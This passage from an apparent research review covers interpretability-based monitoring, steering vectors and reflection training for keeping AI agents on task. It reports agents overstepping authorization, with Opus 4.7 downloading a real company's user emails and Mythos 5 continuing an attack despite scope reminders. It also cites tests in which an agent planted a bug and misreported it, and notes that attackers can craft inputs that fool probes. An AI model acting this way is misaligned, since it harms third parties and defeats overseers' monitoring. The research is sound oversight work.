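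Some important mistakes also can't be expressed in a single word. In 89% of its answers, Opus 4.7 told the researchers that its target was a real company, and in 75% it said it was authorized to access the company's system. Monitoring for the word "real" would have detected the correct belief but not the false assumption about permission. Gurnee and colleagues have extended the J-lens to some multi-token phrases, but whoever runs the monitor still has to know which phrases to look for.

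Probes can fail on new kinds of input, as the drop from 96% to 58% on plain-text attacks shows. Earlier research found that attackers who know about a probe can craft inputs that make a model's internal states look harmless, but Kale and Vishwanath did not test such attackers. *DriftNet* points out that methods that read internal states require access to the model's internals as it runs, which customers of closed models do not have.

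It also matters when a monitor reads the model's state. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of the exercise's scope, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the latest message, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. A reading taken just after an instruction could therefore greatly overestimate how long the model would follow it. Since models often form usable task representations only just before they need them, a monitor may have to take readings throughout a run.

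### What adequate validation would require

A convincing test would compare each failure with a harmless run of similar length, timing and format. It would also include a baseline without access to the model's internal states, because a probe that does no better than a word counter is hardly worth using. Each case should be labeled with what the model went on to do, so that flagging an attack the model ignored does not count as a success.

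The NLA readings of Mythos 5 need a similar control. Researchers could insert a written statement that the environment is simulated into runs where the evidence clearly supports it and runs where the evidence clearly contradicts it. If the NLA described the environment as real equally often in both, the 19% would be noise. If it did so much more often when the evidence contradicted the statement, that would suggest that the model represents the truth while writing something else.

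Researchers have to measure a monitor's false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, using an alert threshold they fixed beforehand. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 harmless runs with no false alarms. Real failures are too rare to estimate the detection rate as precisely, so researchers have to create most of the test cases artificially. They should therefore hold back whole categories of failure, such as mistaken authorization, and test whether a monitor developed without them can still detect them.

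The alert must also come early enough for someone to intervene. Mythos 5 settled on its plan at around action 67 and published the package at around action 1,400, which would have left plenty of time. There would have been much less time with Opus 4.7, which found the real company at around action 1,816 and had downloaded the email addresses of all its users by action 1,861.

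## Whether task selection can be steered

A monitor can raise an alert but can't switch a model to the right task. One proposal for switching the model is to find where it stores its goal and replace that goal with a different one.

### Retargeting the search

Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, calls this strategy "Just Retarget the Search". Suppose a capable model contains a general problem-solver that takes a goal as input and searches for ways to achieve it. With good enough interpretability tools, developers would:

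1. find the model's internal concept for what they want it to pursue, such as the user's intention;
2. find the search process;
3. rewire the search so that this concept is its goal.

This would let developers set a model's goal directly, removing the risk that training gives it a different goal from the one they intended. They would still have to choose the right goal, and Wentworth doubts that the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous.

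The proposal assumes that the model's concepts match human ones closely enough to find, and that the model has a search process whose goal can change. Critics who commented on the post mostly disputed the second assumption. One argued that search takes a lot of compute, so an efficient model might compare only ten plans, and most of its skill would lie in generating them. Another pointed to the chess program Stockfish, which combines search with heuristics built for winning. If its goal were to keep as many pawns as possible, it could still search, but the heuristics would no longer help. Defenders replied that many heuristics depend on the environment rather than the goal. For example, straight-line distance is a useful guide to any destination in a maze. They also noted that people can take on almost any job, from moderating online debates to finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice.

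Some evidence supports the first assumption. Claude has an internal state for "spider", and swapping it for "ant" changes the answer. But "what the user intends" is a much harder concept to locate than "spider". The evidence for the second assumption is weaker. Injecting a function vector can make a model perform a different task, so for short tasks there is something like a slot for the goal. However, these vectors mostly trigger abilities the model already has, and none of the experiments shows that they feed into a general search. There also seems to be more than one slot, since the vector for a task changes with the prompt's format, and the model keeps forming new task states as it writes.

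### Steering with the vector for an instruction

Researchers have tested a more modest version of this idea, which is to steer a model by adding c × u to its residual stream, where u is a vector of length 1 for an instruction and c is the strength. To find u, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, ran each request with and without an instruction, such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with and without a demand for valid JSON. They averaged the differences between the two states at the last token. For instructions about format, they set the strength with the formula:

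c = average position along u when the instruction is present − current position along u

As an invented example, if prompts that ask for JSON have an average position of 8 and the current state is at 3, then c is 5. If the state is already at 8, the method adds nothing. The researchers applied the method at one layer and at every token, because models tend to follow instructions less closely as they write.

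They tested four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on instructions about format and language. Without a written instruction, the models complied about 10% of the time by accident, and adding a steering vector raised this to about 30%. A written instruction worked better, with 60 to 90% compliance, and adding the vector to it clearly helped in two of the four models. Steering for length was more flexible. As the strength of a vector for brevity rose from 0 to 40, one movie plot shrank from 324 words to 23.

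Two failures show what these vectors contain. In the first, the instruction was to end the answer with a particular sentence, which differed from prompt to prompt. Averaging over the prompts removed the specific sentence, so the vector could not supply it. In the second, adding the vector for "do not use this word" made the word more likely. Stolfo and colleagues made the word less likely by subtracting the vector for "include this word" instead.

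The second failure is consistent with Dehaene and Naccache's finding that Claude seems to need a representation of a country to avoid naming it. It also raises a concern for oversight, because a vector taken from an instruction not to attack a system might promote the attack.

### Which weights carry an instruction

A steering vector summarizes the work of many components. To find out which ones produce it, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions. They gave both versions the same prompt, copied the weights of one component from the trained version into the base model, and measured how much this helped:

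share restored = (match after copying − match in base model) ÷ (match in trained model − match in base model)

The match is the cosine similarity between the model's state and the steering vector for the instruction. Ordinary activation patching can identify a component that only passes on a signal from elsewhere. Copying weights tests whether the component's own parameters help create the signal.

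The results suggest that neurons in early layers produce the signal, attention heads in the middle layers gather and route it, and later neurons turn it into output. The main example was an instruction to write in English capitals. Ablating a few of the middle heads severely hurt performance, but restoring those heads alone recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. This comparison may understate what the heads contribute, because the researchers copied only the heads' query and output weights, not their key and value weights.

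The same three stages appeared for all six instructions in the study, but the components were mostly different. When the researchers restored the 2,000 early neurons that mattered most for one instruction, performance usually improved most on that instruction. So the models share a general arrangement but have no common set of parts that a developer could rewire for every instruction. These six instructions were also the easy cases, because the steering vectors for the other instructions in the test set were too weak to use.

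### Inputs that move the wrong way

Steering can work on average and still have the opposite of the intended effect on many inputs. In a hypothetical case, a steering vector raises the score of the desired answer by 3 points on 60% of prompts and lowers it by 2 points on the other 40%, so the average rises by 1 point.

Steering vectors often move some inputs in the wrong direction. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports that this happened to almost half of the inputs in many of the worst-affected datasets. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) compared vectors built from different kinds of prompt. Every kind raised the average score, but 29 to 43% of the samples moved in the wrong direction.

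Steering is unreliable partly because models favor certain answer tokens, such as "A" over "B", even when the training examples are balanced. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), which reviews the earlier results, adds that steering had less effect when the prompt also contained instructions for or against the behavior. Steering vectors worked best on new prompts when the model already showed the behavior without steering.

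Experimenters can screen out some bad steering vectors in advance by checking the differences that are averaged to make each one. A vector works more reliably when those differences point in similar directions. But this check applies to a whole dataset, so it does not identify the inputs on which steering will backfire.

A steering vector's strength also depends on which states are used to build it. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) varied only those states and found that the strongest vectors came from points where the model was about to produce the behavior. The behavior's presence in the text did not by itself explain their strength. This fits the finding by Li and colleagues that usable task states form just before the model needs them.

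### Comparison with plain prompting

Anyone who wants a model to do something can also just ask. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared the two approaches on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each method had to work a concept into the answer to an unrelated request. A language model graded the answers from 0 to 2 on use of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency, and the researchers combined the grades:

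score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

This average penalizes low grades heavily, and a zero on any of the three makes the score zero. The researchers also tested how well each method detects a concept in existing text.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Vector trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average states | 0.942 | 0.239 |
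| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting was by far the best steering method. The probe was one of the best detectors but one of the worst steering methods, so a direction that reveals what a model represents may be nearly useless for changing it. With every method, stronger steering also made the answers less relevant to the request.

The sparse autoencoders did badly partly because their features had poor labels. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabeled such features using the tags that people attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With better labels, steering scored almost as high as a common form of fine-tuning had on the benchmark, but still lower than prompting. They note that prompting has an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions.

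The best method also depends on the behavior. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), which tested Llama 3.1 8B, steering scored 90.8 on personality traits and prompting scored 87.9. On imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. A vector can strengthen a tendency the model already has, but it seems unable to supply the many facts needed to imitate a particular person. A single vector also has trouble with tasks that run in both directions.

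### How much steering is too much

If steering is too weak it does nothing, and if it is too strong the text falls apart. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, measured the range in between, using the vector that a single MLP neuron adds to the residual stream. Each later layer rescales the state before reading it, which keeps the state's direction but discards its length. So the important quantity is how far the addition turns the state toward the neuron's vector:

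g = length of the addition ÷ length of the state

alignment = g ÷ √(1 + g²)

The formula holds if the two vectors start at right angles, as they nearly did for most neurons. Adding a vector one third as long as the state gives an alignment of 0.32, and adding a vector 1.5 times as long as the state gives 0.83.

Liu found a neuron in Qwen3-4B that switched the output from English to Chinese on all 12 test prompts. The output switched at an alignment of about 0.32 and broke down into repetition at about 0.84. Between these values, the model wrote in Chinese even when the prompt told it to answer only in English. Liu and colleagues had earlier needed a whole direction in the residual stream to switch this model's language.

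A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B made the model multiply when asked to add. The switch began at an alignment of 0.3 to 0.4, and the text again broke down near 0.84. None of ten random neurons from the same layer had this effect. Liu and colleagues had earlier found no direction that switched Qwen3-4B between two methods of doing arithmetic, but choosing an operation is a different decision from choosing a method.

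The switch to Chinese appeared with the first new token, but the switch to multiplication appeared only after about eight tokens, when the model gave the product of the two numbers. A test of only the next token would therefore have missed the arithmetic switch. When Liu stopped adding the vector, the model usually continued in Chinese but mostly went back to addition. The Chinese text it had already written explains the difference. Without steering, the model continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts when given a Chinese opening.

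Some neurons have no usable range, for three reasons:

- **The text breaks down too early.** In Gemma-3-4B this happens at an alignment of about 0.3, roughly where the language and arithmetic switches begin to work in other models. Nearly all of the length of Gemma's state lies along one dimension, so even a small addition in another direction can overwhelm the remaining information.
- **The neuron cannot push hard enough.** Gemma also rescales the output of each MLP before adding it to the residual stream. However active the tested neurons became, they could not raise the alignment above 0.19.
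- **The neuron comes too late.** In the last tenth of the layers in Qwen models, two neurons had no effect at any strength that kept the text coherent, because too few layers remained to act on the change.

Liu's main rule is that a neuron can control a behavior if the behavior switches before the text breaks down. Liu concedes that this is close to a definition, so the real test is whether the switching and breakdown points can be predicted in advance. For 15 new neurons, Liu predicted the breakdown point from the model's weights and one ordinary run, with an average error of 0.14. Liu also predicted whether each neuron had a usable range and was right for 11 of the 15, but always guessing "yes" would have been right for ten. Liu cannot yet calculate the switching point from the weights.

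### Letting the strength vary

Most steering methods use the same strength at every token. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) points out that this can overemphasize an instruction and make the text worse, and proposes adjusting the strength at each step. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that a written prompt strongly changes the model's state at some tokens and barely affects it at others. A steering method they trained to imitate this pattern compared favorably with prompting on AxBench.

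Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, use a small gate in each layer to set the strength from the current state h:

strength = w · h + b

The steering direction stays fixed, and training adjusts only w and b to make text with the desired property more likely. To get two properties at once, such as Korean and humor, the researchers train both sets of gates together, because each addition changes the state that the other gates take as input.

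The experiments covered 126 combinations of a language and a behavior in nine models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Gates trained together scored 82.5 out of 100, compared with 72.4 for prompting, 64.8 for gates trained separately and 49.6 for constant steering. The gates also worked in languages not used to train them.

This is the strongest result for steering over prompting so far, but the comparison favors the gates, which learned from examples of the desired output while the prompts did not. Light fine-tuning on the same examples would be a fairer comparison. The gates also reduced accuracy on tests of general knowledge and reasoning. In two Llama models, average accuracy fell from 70.7% without steering to 63.9% with two sets of gates, although constant steering for two properties lowered it to 41.6%. The gates control only how strongly the model is steered toward properties that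 a person has already chosen, so they do not determine which task the situation calls for.

### Training what a model would say if interrupted

Steering has to continue for as long as the model runs. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a way to change the model's internal states through training instead. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say about a situation should also change how it acts there, even if nobody asks. Gurnee and colleagues call the method counterfactual reflection training, and tested it on Claude Haiku 4.5:

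1. Give the model 10,000 tasks and cut off each attempt at a random point.
2. Add a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. Have the model write a reflection on its situation, with 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution (its statement of how Claude should behave) in view.
4. Remove the principles and train the model to produce the reflection, without training it on any of the actions that came before.

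In the tests, nobody interrupted the model or asked it to reflect. The first test used 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one itself. When asked for a progress report, the model could admit this or present the bug as real. The second used 100 role-plays in which the system prompt contained a secret instruction to deceive the user, for example by exaggerating legal risks to win a larger fee. Both tests were scored from 0 (fully honest) to 1 (fully dishonest).

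| Test | Original model | After training | Original, words ablated | After training, words ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Secret instruction | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the J-space before the model answered. The last two columns show the results after the researchers ablated the J-lens vectors for these words. In the first test, the ablation removed nearly all of the improvement, so the trained model probably used these representations when it admitted planting the bug.

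The result of the second test is less clear, because the ablation also made the original model more deceptive. The gap between the two models was 0.33 before the ablation and 0.25 after it, so about three quarters of the benefit did not depend on the ablated words. Both tests measure honesty, which some of the training questions asked about directly. It is not yet known whether the method improves behavior that the reflections do not mention.

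The method could also make monitoring harder. If training puts "honest" into the J-space in many situations, the word's presence there will be weaker evidence of what the model is about to do.

### From better averages to a guarantee

These methods have mostly improved average scores on short tests, but an agent in use may take thousands of actions in situations nobody tested. Mythos 5's PyPI run, for example, lasted 1,881 actions. If steering worked on 99.9% of actions and its failures were independent, it would work on every action in a run of that length only about 15% of the time.

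A guarantee would also require evidence that the model cannot return to the old task by other means. When Xu subtracted a character from the model's state, the model recovered it from the description in the prompt. A model could similarly recover an old goal from a long transcript of work toward it.

A more demanding test of steering would fix the vector and its strength in advance, then use long runs, unfamiliar tasks and prompts that push in the opposite direction. It would report how many runs got worse, as well as the average. It would also include a search for inputs that defeat the steering, because a random sample may contain few of them. A similar test of reflection training could use the replayed attack on a software maintainer, which Mythos 5 continued despite all the clarifications. If reflections about honesty in ordinary work made a model stop that attack, the training would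 have changed more than its answers to questions about honesty.

To test whether an agent's search can be retargeted, an experimenter could give the agent a long task in an unfamiliar environment, then replace its representation of the goal halfway through without changing the transcript. If the search can be retargeted, the agent should abandon its old plans and make new ones, even for a goal it has no practiced way of reaching. If it succeeded only with familiar goals, the replacement would probably be triggering existing routines. If it went back to the old goal when the intervention stopped, the experimenter would have changed only a temporary copy of the goal, and the agent could rebuild the original from the transcript.
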